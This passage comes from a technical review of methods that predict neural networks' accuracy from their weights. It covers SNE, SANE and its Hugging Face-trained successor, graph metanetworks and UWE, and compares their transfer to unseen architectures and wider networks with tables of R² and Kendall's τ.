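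Andreis and colleagues tried one larger change by applying the predictors from this test to small transformers trained on MNIST, with about five times as many weights as the training networks. SNE scored 0.46 when trained on MNIST networks, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 networks and 0.37 on SVHN networks. DeepSets scored between 0.19 and 0.20, and the neural graph could not process the transformers. SNE's lead is clearer here, although a τ of 0.33 means that it ordered only two thirds of the pairs correctly. SNE marks a transformer's weight matrices as linear layers, but the only linear layers in its training networks were the final ones that produce the answer, so it was never trained on linear layers used for attention.

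The SVHN-trained SNE also reached a τ of 0.67 on SVHN networks, 0.61 on MNIST networks and 0.68 on CIFAR-10 networks from the zoos of Schürholt and colleagues. Hyper-representations, the unsupervised encoder described earlier, scored 0.45, 0.15 and 0.10, even though it had trained on networks from one of these zoos. The SNE figures come from a single trained model, and those for hyper-representations come from that method's own earlier publication.

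All of these tests score only the order of the networks, not the level of the predicted accuracies.

### Comparisons in later work

Later papers have done little to check SNE's transfer results. *Finite Probes Suffice* lists SNE beside newer methods, but only on networks from the zoo SNE was trained on. The SNE scores are identical to those Andreis and colleagues published, so they appear to be copied rather than measured again.

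Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, ran a more demanding test of transfer to unseen architectures. They did not include SNE among their baselines, but they object to methods that, like SNE, cut weights into windows, because these methods do not enforce permutation symmetry. Their own metanetwork, the Universal Weight Encoder (UWE), enforces this symmetry and still accepts many architectures. A program traces the input network's code to find which rows and columns of its weight matrices must move together when neurons change places. UWE then processes each such group so that the order of its members has no effect. This undercuts the main argument for SNE's penalty, that exact symmetry requires a new metanetwork for every architecture. However, the tracing program rejects networks with components it has no rules for, including the rotary position encodings common in language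 models.

Kozyra and Bronstein trained 1,200 image transformers on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They used 100 architectures and trained each with 12 combinations of learning rate and amount of data. In the main comparison, the metanetworks learned from networks of 43 architectures, then ranked the 12 networks of each of seven unseen architectures by average loss. UWE had an average τ of 0.80, and the best baseline, a version of the neural graph, had 0.55. On eight architectures larger than any in training, the best scores were 0.75 for UWE and 0.58 for the baselines.

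These scores are not directly comparable with SNE's, because the networks and the quantity predicted both differ. But they suggest that variety in the training zoo is not enough for transfer to new architectures, since the neural graph ranked unseen architectures far less well than UWE after training on the same 43. Exact symmetry isn't enough either. When Kozyra and Bronstein removed the part of a small version of UWE that lets distant layers exchange information, its τ on unseen architectures fell from 0.71 to 0.33, although the symmetry was intact. They trained each metanetwork only once, and all their input networks were transformers of one family trained on one dataset. UWE has not been tested on transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, which SNE attempted.

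## Encoders of weight tokens trained on laboratory zoos and on public models

Most of the predictors described so far needed thousands of networks of known accuracy. Public repositories hold far more networks than any zoo, but many come without records of their accuracy or even of their training data. Encoders that train without accuracy labels, such as hyper-representations, can still learn from these networks. But hyper-representations took in the whole weight vector at once, which limited each encoder to one architecture and to small networks. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) removed both limits with the Sequential Autoencoder for Neural Embeddings (SANE), which treats a network as a long sequence of short pieces.

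### How SANE encodes a network

1. SANE rescales the weights layer by layer, then arranges each layer as a matrix with one row per output channel. It cuts each row into weight tokens of a fixed length and fills up the last one with zeros. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network with about 12 million weights, the tokens have 288 entries. A 3×3 convolution with 64 input channels has 576 weights per output channel, so each row gives exactly two tokens. The whole network gives about 50,000.
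2. Each token receives three position marks: its place in the whole sequence, the number of its layer and its place within that layer.
3. A transformer takes a window of consecutive tokens, usually 256 for ResNet-18, and turns each token into a code of 128 numbers that also depends on the other tokens in the window.
4. A second transformer tries to rebuild the original tokens from their codes. The pair forms an autoencoder, and training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt weights, leaving out the padding.
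5. To predict accuracy, SANE sets the second transformer aside, encodes every window and averages all the token codes into one vector of 128 numbers. A linear model, fitted to networks of known accuracy, then predicts accuracy from this vector.

The training objective has a second part:

total loss = (1 − γ) × reconstruction error + γ × contrastive loss

The contrastive loss is low when the encoder gives similar codes to two versions of the same piece of network with the neurons in different orders, and dissimilar codes to pieces of different networks. The constant γ sets the balance between this loss and the reconstruction loss. SANE also reorders the neurons of every network before training to match its weights as closely as possible to those of one reference network. This alignment reduced the reconstruction error on held-out networks from 0.167 to 0.082. However, it is only straightforward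 when all the networks share one architecture, and Schürholt and colleagues trained each of their encoders on such a zoo.

Training on windows keeps the memory needed for training from growing with the size of the input network. But each token's code then depends on only about half a percent of a ResNet-18, and only the final average combines information from distant layers. Training on longer windows, of up to 2,048 tokens, made little difference. A trained encoder worked best on windows of the length it had trained on, and its reconstruction error doubled when it processed a whole ResNet-18 at once.

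### Accuracy prediction inside the zoo and outside it

Schürholt and colleagues compared linear predictors trained on SANE's codes, on raw weights and on per-layer statistics. The table gives R² for predicting the test accuracy of held-out networks from the same zoo. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

| Zoo | Raw weights | Per-layer statistics | SANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small CNNs | 0.965 | 0.987 | 0.978 |
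| SVHN, small CNNs | 0.910 | 0.985 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10, small CNNs | −7.580 | 0.965 | 0.885 |
| STL-10, small CNNs | −18.818 | 0.919 | 0.305 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18s | not feasible | 0.802 | 0.795 |

SANE does better than the statistics only on SVHN, and it does much worse on STL-10. On two further ResNet-18 zoos, its R² was 0.879 for CIFAR-10 and 0.922 for CIFAR-100, and Schürholt and colleagues describe the statistics as about equally good. SANE made it possible to learn codes for networks a thousand times larger than before, but it did not predict their accuracy better than simple statistics of each layer.

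The ResNet-18 scores are also less impressive than they look. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues point out that the networks in these zoos differ only in their random seed. Most of the variation in accuracy must therefore come from including both early, low-accuracy snapshots and later, high-accuracy snapshots of each training run. SANE's codes predict the number of training epochs with an R² of at least 0.98. A predictor given only the number of epochs might predict accuracy nearly as well as SANE does.

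Schürholt and colleagues tested SANE once on architectures absent from its training. They trained it on Tiny-ImageNet ResNet-18s and applied it to public ResNets and VGGs (an older family of convolutional networks) of various sizes, all trained on ImageNet. They measured how widely the token codes spread within each layer, averaged this over the layers and plotted it against accuracy, without fitting an accuracy predictor. Networks whose codes spread more widely were more accurate.

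This correlation may reflect the networks' depth, which is already known from the architecture, more than how well they were trained. Within these families, larger networks are generally more accurate, and Schürholt and colleagues note that deeper ResNets have more middle layers with high spread, which raises the average. A better test would compare well-trained and badly trained networks of the same depth.

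### An encoder trained on Hugging Face models

Purpose-built zoos can be very large without being varied. Han and colleagues list two with more than a million entries each, but the networks in them have only three or four layers. Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, trained an encoder on vision models downloaded from Hugging Face. They searched for image classification, segmentation, object detection and depth estimation models, and found 22,055. They went through these until they had 2,000 for training and 200 for validation, keeping each model that loaded properly and that their program could split into tokens. They did not check how well the models performed their tasks.

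The collection has 171 billion weights, and its largest network has about 1.3 billion, a hundred times as many as a ResNet-18. Transformers make up 42% and convolutional networks 22%, while another 31% can't be classified by architecture from their names. About half appear to have been trained on some version of ImageNet, and the rest come with no information about their training data.

SANE could not use such a collection as it stood, so Falk and colleagues changed four things.

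- *Weight scale.* Squared error is dominated by layers with large weights, so an autoencoder tends to flatten the layers with small weights towards their mean. SANE dealt with this by rescaling each layer across the whole zoo, but "layer 7" has no common meaning across different architectures. The new encoder divides the errors by the spread of the tokens it is reconstructing, and leaves out the padding when it computes that spread.
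- *Cutting.* The encoder flattens a whole layer before cutting it, instead of cutting each output channel separately. This reduces padding from 20% of each token to 0.01%. However, one token can now straddle two or more output channels, as in chunked set encoding.
- *Positions.* SANE learned a separate vector for every position, and the table of vectors would have become enormous for networks this long. Fixed sine and cosine patterns replace it.
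- *Neuron order.* Falk and colleagues dropped both the alignment and the reordered copies, because they could not tell which reorderings leave an undocumented network's function unchanged. The contrastive loss only compares copies with added noise or missing entries.

Their larger encoder has about 900 million parameters and took about 198 hours to train on one high-end graphics card. A SANE encoder for a single laboratory zoo took about 20 hours to train.

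Falk and colleagues tested accuracy prediction only on ResNet-18s from the laboratory zoos. They compared the public-model encoder with two encoders each trained on a single zoo. The table gives R² for predicting test accuracy.

| Encoder trained on | CIFAR-10 networks | CIFAR-100 networks | Tiny-ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s | 0.917 | 0.956 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet-18s | 0.927 | 0.962 | 0.957 |
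| Public models | 0.694 | 0.916 | 0.903 |

Changing the dataset did not lower the scores of the two laboratory encoders. On CIFAR-10 networks, the encoder trained on CIFAR-100 networks even did slightly better than the one trained on CIFAR-10 networks. But this is a weaker kind of transfer than in the 2020 matrix, where Unterthiner and colleagues applied a finished predictor to new networks, because here only the encoder stayed fixed. For each column of the table, Falk and colleagues fitted a new linear predictor to snapshots of about 70 networks of known accuracy from that column's zoo. The scores show that the codes still contain information about accuracy, but using it would first require training and testing dozens of networks of the target kind. Fitting a new predictor also removes the problem of predicting the wrong overall level of accuracy.

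The public-model encoder did worse in every column, and also in all six comparisons for the generalization gap and the training epoch. On CIFAR-10 networks, it left 31% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, compared with 7% or 8% for the laboratory encoders. Falk and colleagues suggest that its codes must record finer detail to reconstruct such varied networks, which could make it harder for a linear model to extract accuracy. They also suspect that CIFAR-10 models are rarer on Hugging Face. The laboratory encoders may also have had an advantage because they were trained only on ResNet-18s, the architecture used in all three test zoos.

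They did not try to predict the accuracy of any Hugging Face model or any transformer. The encoder handles many architectures, but it is still unknown whether a single accuracy predictor built on it would work across them.

### Generating weights is a different task

Most of the results for SANE and its successors are about generating weights. The method encodes a few trained networks of the target architecture, called anchors or prompt examples. It then samples new codes close to theirs, decodes these into weights and keeps the candidates that score best on validation data. The resulting networks are usually starting points for further training.

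Success at generating weights does not carry over to predicting accuracy. A decoder has to get millions of weights nearly right together to generate a working network, since small errors can ruin the function, while prediction only needs a code with some feature that correlates with accuracy. When Schürholt and colleagues used an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 networks to generate ResNet-18s for Tiny-ImageNet, the new networks were 0.6% accurate, about chance for 200 classes. After one epoch of training they reached 39.4%, against 10.4% from a random start. The five anchors, however, had already trained for 25 epochs and averaged 43%. Generated networks also had a head start on architectures larger than the encoder's training networks, such as ResNet-34, but the advantage was smaller for larger ResNets.

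The public-model encoder does well at generating weights. Falk and colleagues generated starting weights for 25 architectures and trained each network on ImageNet for five epochs. Average accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 40.4% from random weights and 30.7% with a laboratory encoder trained on CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s. The laboratory encoder was competitive on the smaller ResNets but often worse than random weights on transformers.

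The experiment is limited as evidence of transfer for two reasons. First, the anchor for each architecture was a trained model from a public library, so part of the head start probably comes from anchor weights preserved through encoding and decoding. The comparisons don't include further training of the anchor itself. Second, many of the 25 architectures belong to families that were also in the training collection. The model most clearly outside that collection was GPT-2, a language model with about 125 million weights. Its loss fell faster when training started from generated weights than from random ones, although the encoder had trained only on vision models.

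When Falk and colleagues generated ResNet-18s for five image datasets, the larger public-model encoder beat the laboratory encoders on all but CIFAR-10. In accuracy prediction, however, it did worse than the laboratory encoders on every dataset tested. Generation results are therefore poor evidence about weight-based prediction, even when both tasks use the same codes.

Two 2026 extensions of SANE were also designed for purposes other than predicting accuracy. According to Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, one merges trained models and the other aligns network codes with dataset representations.

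### Variety or number

In *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*, Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025) tested whether an encoder improves more when it is trained on more networks or on more varied ones. They used only ResNet-18s and varied the dataset. The table gives the accuracy of the networks their encoders generated, before those networks had any further training. EuroSAT is a set of satellite images.

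| Encoder trained on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 CIFAR-10 networks | 30.2% | 14.9% | 8.5% | 18.9% | 43.9% |
| 100 CIFAR-100 networks | 18.5% | 8.1% | 4.8% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Both sets, 200 networks | 62.5% | 32.0% | 27.2% | 53.9% | 72.1% |

The combined zoo is both more varied and twice as large, so the table alone can't separate the effect of variety from that of size. Falk and colleagues also trained encoders on 50 to 300 networks from one, two or three datasets. With the same number of networks, mixed zoos still gave better results, though results from single-dataset zoos improved a great deal with size. Adding networks from one dataset stopped helping earlier than adding varied ones. Spreading a small number of networks over several datasets made the results worse, probably because the encoder saw too few examples for the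 harder datasets. Variety therefore helps more than the number of networks, but only when the zoo is large enough.

The effect of zoo size is probably overstated, because every encoder made 60 passes through its zoo, so those with larger zoos trained for more steps. In the table, the encoder trained on networks for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, did better on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200, than the encoder trained on networks for CIFAR-100. This doesn't support Falk and colleagues' claim that encoders transferred better to datasets with a similar number of classes.

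The Hugging Face experiments vary the architecture instead. Each encoder in the next table again generated ResNet-18s, and the last three columns give the accuracy of these networks without further training.

| Public models used | Networks | Tokens | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets | 360 | 35 million | 10.7% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| ConvNeXts (newer convolutional networks) | 306 | 100 million | 21.7% | 15.0% | 9.1% |
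| Vision transformers | 2,000 | 590 million | 31.4% | 32.2% | 20.1% |
| All kinds | 2,000 | 740 million | 40.7% | 26.2% | 21.5% |

The encoder trained only on ResNets generated ResNets that performed no better than chance, while those generated by the encoder trained only on transformers did far better. The amount of training data seems to be the reason, because when Falk and colleagues cut the transformer collection to 24 million tokens, the results on these three datasets also fell to chance. Mixing architectures had no clear effect of its own. The encoder trained on the full collection, which had a quarter more tokens, did better than the transformer-only encoder on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100.

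Neither paper repeated these comparisons for accuracy prediction. The only evidence on accuracy prediction is the earlier table, where the encoder with the most varied training data had the lowest scores. The variety may not be the cause, because that encoder was also trained without any method for handling neuron order.

### Neuron order and the ResNet-18 comparison

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues object that encoders of weight tokens ignore the input network's graph structure and symmetries, so they need more training data and tend to do worse. This objection applies fully to the public-model encoder but is slightly too strong for SANE, which aligns neurons and trains on reordered copies. Still, SANE's design doesn't guarantee that reordering the neurons leaves the prediction unchanged.

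The comparison uses 1,600 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with varied learning rates, weight penalties and seeds, with five snapshots of each. All snapshots of a run are on the same side of the train-test split. The flat graph metanetwork in the table is a graph neural network that runs over every channel and weight and has permutation symmetry built in. The scores are Kendall's τ for test accuracy.

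| Predictor | 10% of training data | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANE | 0.584 | 0.614 | 0.633 |
| StatNN | 0.677 | 0.824 | 0.837 |
| Flat graph metanetwork | 0.744 | 0.886 | 0.900 |

With all the training data, SANE ranks about 82% of pairs correctly and the graph metanetwork 95%. SANE's R² is 0.604, well below the 0.879 that Schürholt and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s that differed only in seed and training time. One would expect this drop if the earlier score mostly reflected how long each network had trained. The gap between SANE and the graph metanetwork is just as wide when the task is to predict how badly a classifier does on corrupted images. On that task, SANE had a τ of 0.632, StatNN 0.864 and the graph metanetwork 0.867.

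Kalogeropoulos and colleagues attribute SANE's result mainly to its training set, which they say was about a fifth the size of the original. They don't specify whether they are counting networks, snapshots or tokens. Their set was larger by number of networks, with 1,120 for training compared with the 140 per ResNet zoo that Schürholt and colleagues report. If SANE did have too little data, it might do considerably better with more. Even then, the criticism of SANE would partly stand, because the graph metanetwork and StatNN both ranked networks better with a tenth of the data than SANE did with all of it.

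In the 10% and 50% columns, SANE even had an advantage, because its encoder had trained on the weights of the full training set and only the final predictor was trained on fewer networks. Its score hardly rises with ten times as many labelled networks, so a shortage of labels was probably not the main problem. The codes themselves seem to be missing useful information. One possible cause is the plain average over tokens. About three quarters of a ResNet-18's weights are in the last of its four stages, so that stage dominates the average, whereas StatNN keeps a separate summary for each layer.

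The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry, because the graph metanetwork was trained on accuracy labels throughout, while SANE's encoder was trained to reconstruct weights without labels. StatNN's results were much closer to the graph metanetwork's than to SANE's, even though StatNN ignores how neurons connect. Training the encoder to reconstruct weights rather than predict accuracy could therefore explain as much of the gap as ignoring neuron order does. Since all 1,600 networks share one architecture and one dataset, the graph metanetwork's lead is established only for networks like those it was trained on.

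## Graph metanetworks tested on mixed architectures and wider networks

The flat graph metanetwork that ranked ResNet-18s so well belongs to a family of predictors that take a network as a graph. Two groups developed the approach at about the same time: Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, and Kofinas and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks*. Both groups wanted a single metanetwork that accepts many architectures and gives the same prediction however a network's neurons are ordered. Lim and colleagues also tested accuracy prediction on networks wider than any in training, but at most twice as wide.

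### From a network to a parameter graph

A parameter graph has a node for each neuron or channel of the input network, and edges that carry the weights between them. Take the two-neuron network from the first section, with h₁ = max(0, 2x + 1), h₂ = max(0, −x + 3) and y = 5h₁ − 4h₂. Its graph has four nodes, for x, h₁, h₂ and y, and four edges for the weights:

- x to h₁, carrying 2
- x to h₂, carrying −1
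- h₁ to y, carrying 5
- h₂ to y, carrying −4

The graph must also include the biases, 1 and 3. Kofinas and colleagues store each bias on its neuron's node. Lim and colleagues add one extra node per layer, connect it to every neuron in that layer, and store the biases on these edges. The biases of a layer can then affect one another in a single round of processing, while Kofinas and colleagues' design requires at least two.

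Nodes and edges also have labels for their layer and type. All neurons in a hidden layer share one label, because their order is arbitrary. Each input and output has its own label, because swapping the outputs for "cat" and "dog" would change the network's answers.

Swapping the two hidden neurons changes the flattened vector but leaves the graph the same. One hidden node still has an incoming weight of 2, a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of 5, and the other still has −1, 3 and −4.

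A graph with one node per activation would be wasteful for convolutions, because the network applies each filter weight at every position in the image. Four weights could be used to compute about a thousand activations. The parameter graph avoids this waste with a separate rule for each type of layer.

- *Convolutions.* Each channel is one node. Lim and colleagues draw one edge for every filter weight between two channels and label it with its position in the filter, so a 3×3 filter gives nine parallel edges. Kofinas and colleagues use a single edge that carries all nine numbers, padded with zeros to a maximum filter size chosen before training.
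- *Normalization layers.* These standardize the values passing through, then multiply each channel by a learned scale and add a learned shift. Lim and colleagues add one node for the scales and one for the shifts, both connected to every channel. Kofinas and colleagues give each channel a second node, with the scale on the edge between the two and the shift on the new node.
- *Residual connections.* These add a layer's input to its output and have no weights of their own, so both groups draw them as edges with a fixed weight of 1. The edges matter because they restrict reordering. If a network adds two layers neuron by neuron, both layers must be reordered together.
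- *Attention.* There is a node for each dimension of the layer's input, of its internal vectors and of its output. The query, key and value weights lie on edges from the input to the internal nodes, and the output weights on edges from there to the output.

Lim and colleagues' rules convert the small CNN zoo's 4,970-weight architecture into a graph with 4,970 edges, 59 channel nodes and four bias nodes, regardless of image size. Their program builds these graphs automatically by converting each layer and joining the results, but it only handles layer types that have a rule.

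### One round of message passing

A graph metanetwork gives each node i a vector vᵢ, which starts with the node's labels, and each edge between i and j a vector eᵢⱼ, which starts with the weight and the edge's labels. In the accuracy experiments of Lim and colleagues, each round of message passing applies two updates:

vᵢ ← A(vᵢ, sum over neighbors j of B(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ))

eᵢⱼ ← C(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ)

A, B and C are small fully connected networks with learned weights. B computes a message for each edge, A combines the sum of a node's incoming messages with the vector it already has, and C updates each edge from the nodes at its two ends. After the last round, the metanetwork averages the edge vectors and turns the result into a prediction:

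predicted accuracy = D(average of all eᵢⱼ)

D is another learned function, whose last step maps its output to between 0 and 1.

With hand-chosen functions A and B, such updates can compute the output of the two-neuron network. Every node holds a single number, B multiplies that number by the weight on the edge, and A adds the bias and, for hidden neurons, replaces negative results with zero. If the node for x starts with 1, then after one round h₁ holds 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 and h₂ holds −1 + 3 = 2. After the second round, y holds 5 × 3 − 4 × 2 = 7, which is the network's output for x = 1.

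Lim and colleagues prove that message passing can reproduce the output of any feedforward network in this way, provided the graph has a node for every activation, as the parameter graphs of fully connected networks do. They also prove that graph metanetworks can reproduce StatNN on fully connected networks, but this proof needs an extra vector shared by the whole graph, and they left that vector out of their accuracy experiments. Both proofs show only that suitable functions exist. Training adjusts A, B, C and D to reduce the error on the example networks, and may produce much cruder functions. Reproducing a network's output also takes one round of message passing per layer, so a metanetwork with four rounds could not do it for a ten-layer network.

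The same learned functions work on a graph of any size because A, B and C each operate on one node or edge at a time, and a sum can have any number of terms. A wider or deeper network only requires applying them more times. Ma and colleagues point out that the number of learned parameters does not depend on the width of the input network.

Reordering neurons also leaves the prediction unchanged. If h₁ and h₂ are swapped in the file, each still receives the same messages from the same neighbors, so it ends every round with the same vector. The sum at y has the same two terms in the opposite order, so neither it nor the final average changes. The metanetwork therefore doesn't need the penalty used by SNE or the reordered training copies used by SANE.

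However, two networks with the same graph do not always compute the same function. Each attention layer in Lim and colleagues' transformers has two heads, which compute separate attention patterns, but the graphs do not record which head an internal dimension belongs to. Moving a dimension from one head to the other would change what the transformer computes without changing the prediction. This omission probably does little harm on normally trained networks, because training doesn't produce pairs that differ in this way.

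### Accepting a network is easier than judging it

A graph metanetwork predicts a plausible-looking accuracy for any graph it can process, even if the network is ten times as deep as any in training. D always outputs a number between 0 and 1, so the output doesn't show whether the input was unfamiliar. Permutation symmetry guarantees only that copies of a network with reordered neurons get the same prediction, which can still be badly wrong.

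Summing messages is an obvious weak point. If a layer doubles in width, each neuron in the next layer receives twice as many messages from it. Under common initialization rules, the weights also start out about 30% smaller. The metanetwork then has to process sums unlike those it trained on, and its output may be arbitrary. Ma and colleagues note that nothing in the architecture of earlier graph metanetworks constrains their predictions at unseen sizes.

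Kofinas and colleagues label each layer with a vector learned for that layer number, which causes trouble when a network is deeper than those used in training. If the deepest training network has five layers, the vector for a sixth layer is never trained.

### Tests on networks up to twice as wide

Lim and colleagues built two zoos of about 30,000 image classifiers each, all trained on CIFAR-10. The first, Varying CNNs, contains ordinary convolutional networks with 970 to 21,165 weights. They differ in width, number of layers and type of normalization. The second, Diverse Architectures, contains networks with up to 87,658 weights, with about 6,000 of each of five kinds:

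- ordinary CNNs
- CNNs that process an image as one long line of pixels
- set networks, which treat an image as a set of pixels labelled with their positions
- ResNets
- small vision transformers

As in the small CNN zoo, the training settings varied widely, with three optimizers and learning rates spanning a hundredfold range. But the best networks reached 77.5% accuracy in the first zoo and 87.8% in the second, compared with 56% for the best CIFAR-10 networks of Unterthiner and colleagues.

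Lim and colleagues trained metanetworks on three different training sets from each zoo. The first had 15,000 randomly chosen networks, about half the zoo, and the second had 1,500. The third had only the narrowest networks of each kind, and the test set contained all the wider ones. In the third case, they also tuned the metanetworks only on narrow networks, so the wide networks did not influence the choice of settings.

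| Kind of network | Width in training | Widths in the test | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs of both kinds | 24 | 28 and 32 | 1.33× |
| Set networks | 32 | 64 | 2× |
| ResNets | 16 | 32 | 2× |
| Vision transformers | 32 | 48 | 1.5× |

Only width was new in this test. The training set covered all five kinds of network and the same range of depths, and every network was trained on CIFAR-10.

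Lim and colleagues compared their graph metanetwork (GMN) with two baselines that also accept networks of any size. The Deep Meta-Classifier (DMC) flattens all the weights into one list and runs a one-dimensional convolutional network over it, so it has no permutation symmetry. DeepSets is the unordered-set baseline also used in the tests of SNE. In the table, "Mixed" means Diverse Architectures.

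| Training networks | Predictor | R², CNNs | τ, CNNs | R², mixed | τ, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000, all widths | DeepSets | 0.778 | 0.697 | 0.562 | 0.559 |
| | DMC | 0.948 | 0.876 | 0.957 | 0.883 |
| | GMN | 0.978 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.908 |
| 1,500, all widths | DeepSets | 0.692 | 0.648 | 0.126 | 0.290 |
| | DMC | 0.816 | 0.762 | 0.810 | 0.758 |
| | GMN | 0.876 | 0.797 | 0.918 | 0.828 |
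| Narrowest only | DeepSets | 0.741 | 0.683 | 0.128 | 0.380 |
| | DMC | 0.387 | 0.760 | near 0 | 0.566 |
| | GMN | 0.891 | 0.870 | 0.768 | 0.780 |

The graph metanetwork has the best score in every column of every group. Training it on narrow networks instead of 15,000 networks of all widths lowers its τ on CNNs by 0.045 and its R² by 0.087. On the mixed zoo, τ falls by 0.128 and R² by 0.207, so the share of network pairs it orders correctly drops from 95% to 89%.

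Part of this fall could come from having fewer training examples. If each width is about equally common, the third training set had roughly 8,000 CNNs or 11,000 mixed networks. But on the mixed zoo, the graph metanetwork did better after training on 1,500 networks of all widths than on about 11,000 of the narrowest, so the missing widths seem to matter more there than the missing examples. On the CNN zoo, training on the many narrow networks worked better than training on 1,500 random ones, perhaps because widths of 28 and 32 are close to 24. These comparisons are approximate because the third test set contains only wide networks.

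The fall on the mixed zoo is about as large as in the 2020 tests on fully connected networks, where doubling the width lowered a much simpler predictor's τ by 0.10 to 0.17. Yet three of the five kinds of network in the mixed zoo grew by less than a factor of two. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in many ways, and the 2020 predictor was scored on each width separately, which is easier. The graph metanetwork scores well on wide networks mainly because it started from a high level, and there is little evidence that it is unusually robust to width.

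On wide CNNs, DMC still ranks networks fairly well but predicts their actual accuracy much less well. Its τ is 0.760, almost the same as after training on 1,500 networks of all widths, but its R² is only 0.387 instead of 0.816. The R² also varied greatly across five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.229. DeepSets changes least on the CNN zoo, where its τ drops by only 0.014, but its predictions were weak to begin with.

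Lim and colleagues suggest that the graph metanetwork performs best because it can represent more functions than DeepSets and respects symmetries that DMC ignores. The comparison doesn't separate these causes from others, such as the labels for each weight's layer and type that the graph metanetwork receives and DeepSets doesn't.

The scores on the mixed zoo are also hard to interpret because they pool all five kinds of network. The kinds probably differ in typical accuracy, so a predictor could get part of its score by recognising a network's kind. Lim and colleagues did not include a baseline that used only the architecture, which would have measured how much this helps. The pooled scores also don't show whether predictions worsened most for the ResNets and set networks, whose width doubled. And because the third test set has no narrow networks, it doesn't test whether the predictor could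 choose correctly between a narrow network and a wide one.

### CNN Wild Park

To test whether one metanetwork could learn from many different designs together, Kofinas and colleagues trained 2,800 small CNNs on CIFAR-10 and saved 117,241 snapshots, about 42 per network. This zoo, CNN Wild Park, is more irregular than Varying CNNs. Each network has two to five layers, and each layer has its own number of channels (4 to 32), filter size (3×3, 5×5 or 7×7) and activation function (one of six). Some networks also have skip connections between randomly chosen layers.

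They tested two versions of their metanetwork: one that uses message passing, much like the procedure above, and a transformer in which every node can exchange information with every other node in each round. Both receive each layer's activation function as a label, and the table also includes scores without that label.

| Predictor | τ | τ without activation labels |
|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.719 | – |
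| Message passing | 0.804 | 0.778 |
| Graph transformer | 0.817 | 0.728 |

On the small CNN zoo, where all networks share one design, the same three predictors had a τ between 0.915 and 0.935. Ranking networks of mixed designs is therefore harder, even after training on a similar mixture. StatNN's τ is 0.020 below the transformer's on the small CNN zoo and 0.098 below it on the mixed zoo. Without activation labels, the transformer loses almost all of its lead on the mixed zoo.

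Kofinas and colleagues conclude that the architecture provides crucial information and that the weights alone appear insufficient. This makes sense because the same weights compute a different function if the activation function changes. But a metanetwork could also use the architecture information as a shortcut, by learning which activation functions tended to train badly in this zoo. That shortcut might fail on networks trained differently.

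Kofinas and colleagues kept all snapshots of a training run on the same side of the split, which prevents the near-duplicate problem described in the first section. They did not hold out any architectures, but most test networks probably still combine the same elements in a way that no training network did. Each layer has 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 possible combinations of channel number, filter size and activation function, so three layers already allow over 370,000 designs.

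However, every depth, width, filter size and activation function in the test set also appears in the training set. The test shows that a graph metanetwork can handle new combinations of familiar parts, but not whether it can handle unseen depths or widths, such as ten layers or 64 channels. When Kozyra and Bronstein later held out whole transformer architectures, a version of this metanetwork had an average τ of 0.55. Part of the difference may be that they ranked only finished networks that shared an architecture, whereas many pairs in CNN Wild Park contrast an early snapshot with a late one, which makes them easier to rank.

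### Evidence beyond these tests

Kofinas and colleagues applied their method to wider networks once, but for a different task. They built a learned optimizer, a model that takes in a network's weights and gradients and outputs weight updates. They trained it on a small Fashion MNIST CNN whose layers had 16, 32 and 32 channels, then used it to train a CNN with twice as many channels per layer on CIFAR-10.

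After 1,000 steps on the new dataset, the wider network reached 64.4% accuracy with the message-passing version and 60.8% with the graph transformer. The best learned optimizer without a graph reached 59.1%, and Adam reached 54.8%. On the original Fashion MNIST task, the transformer had been slightly ahead of message passing, at 86.5% against 85.9%.

These results are encouraging for graph-based methods but weak evidence about accuracy prediction. A learned optimizer receives new gradients at every step, which reflect how the network is currently doing on its training data. A weight-based predictor has no such feedback to correct it if its output drifts at a new width. The experiment also changed width and dataset together, so it cannot show the effect of either alone.

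Ma and colleagues describe these early tests as covering only slightly wider networks and reporting limited success. "Limited success" is a little harsh on the CNN result of Lim and colleagues, where the graph metanetwork still ordered more than 93% of pairs correctly, but those networks were only a third wider. When Ma and colleagues tested much wider networks, the scores of unmodified graph metanetworks declined, and predictions stayed stable only with changes to how the metanetwork handles width.

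Size was also a practical obstacle. The graph of a ResNet-18 has about 12 million edges, one per weight. If each edge vector holds 64 numbers, storing the vectors for a single round takes about 3 GB. Lim and colleagues expected standard methods for large graphs to let graph metanetworks process networks with billions of weights, but they had not tried this.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, who reduce computation by pooling the graph by layer and block, found only one earlier metanetwork with built-in symmetry that had been applied to networks with more than tens of thousands of weights. That metanetwork forecasts future weights to speed up training. The largest network it was trained on was a transformer with about 1.6 million weights, and the largest it was tested on was a language model with about 111 million. For the language model, it could use only 5% of the edges, and each prediction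 took more than ten seconds.

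## Vision transformers larger than the training set, and from another pretraining run

Most graph metanetworks need too much memory to process transformers of practical size. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues found a way to process them and ran two tests that earlier work had lacked. In the first, predictors were trained on vision transformers (ViTs) with at most 48 million parameters and tested on ViTs with 60 to 86 million. In the second, they were tested on networks fine-tuned from a pretrained model that none of the training networks had been fine-tuned from. No predictor did well on either test.

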